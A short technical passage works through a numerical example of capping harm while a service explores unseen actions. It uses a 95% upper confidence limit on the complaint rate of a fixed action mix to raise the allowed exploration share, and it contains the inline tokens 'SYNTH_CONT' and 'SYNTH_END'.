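A service could still apply the idea of cautiously tuning one setting to the exploration share. Suppose the cap is 2%, the certified cost is 1%, and the service uses a fixed mix of unseen actions for 1% of 100,000 decisions, or about 1,000 trials. If 20 lead to complaints, a 95% upper limit on the mix's complaint rate is about 2.9%. Using this as h in the earlier formula raises the largest share from 1% to about 53%, though this figure doesn't account for dividing δ between the two limits. The mix has to stay the same because a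 newly added action has no trials, so the service must again assume that it always causes harm.
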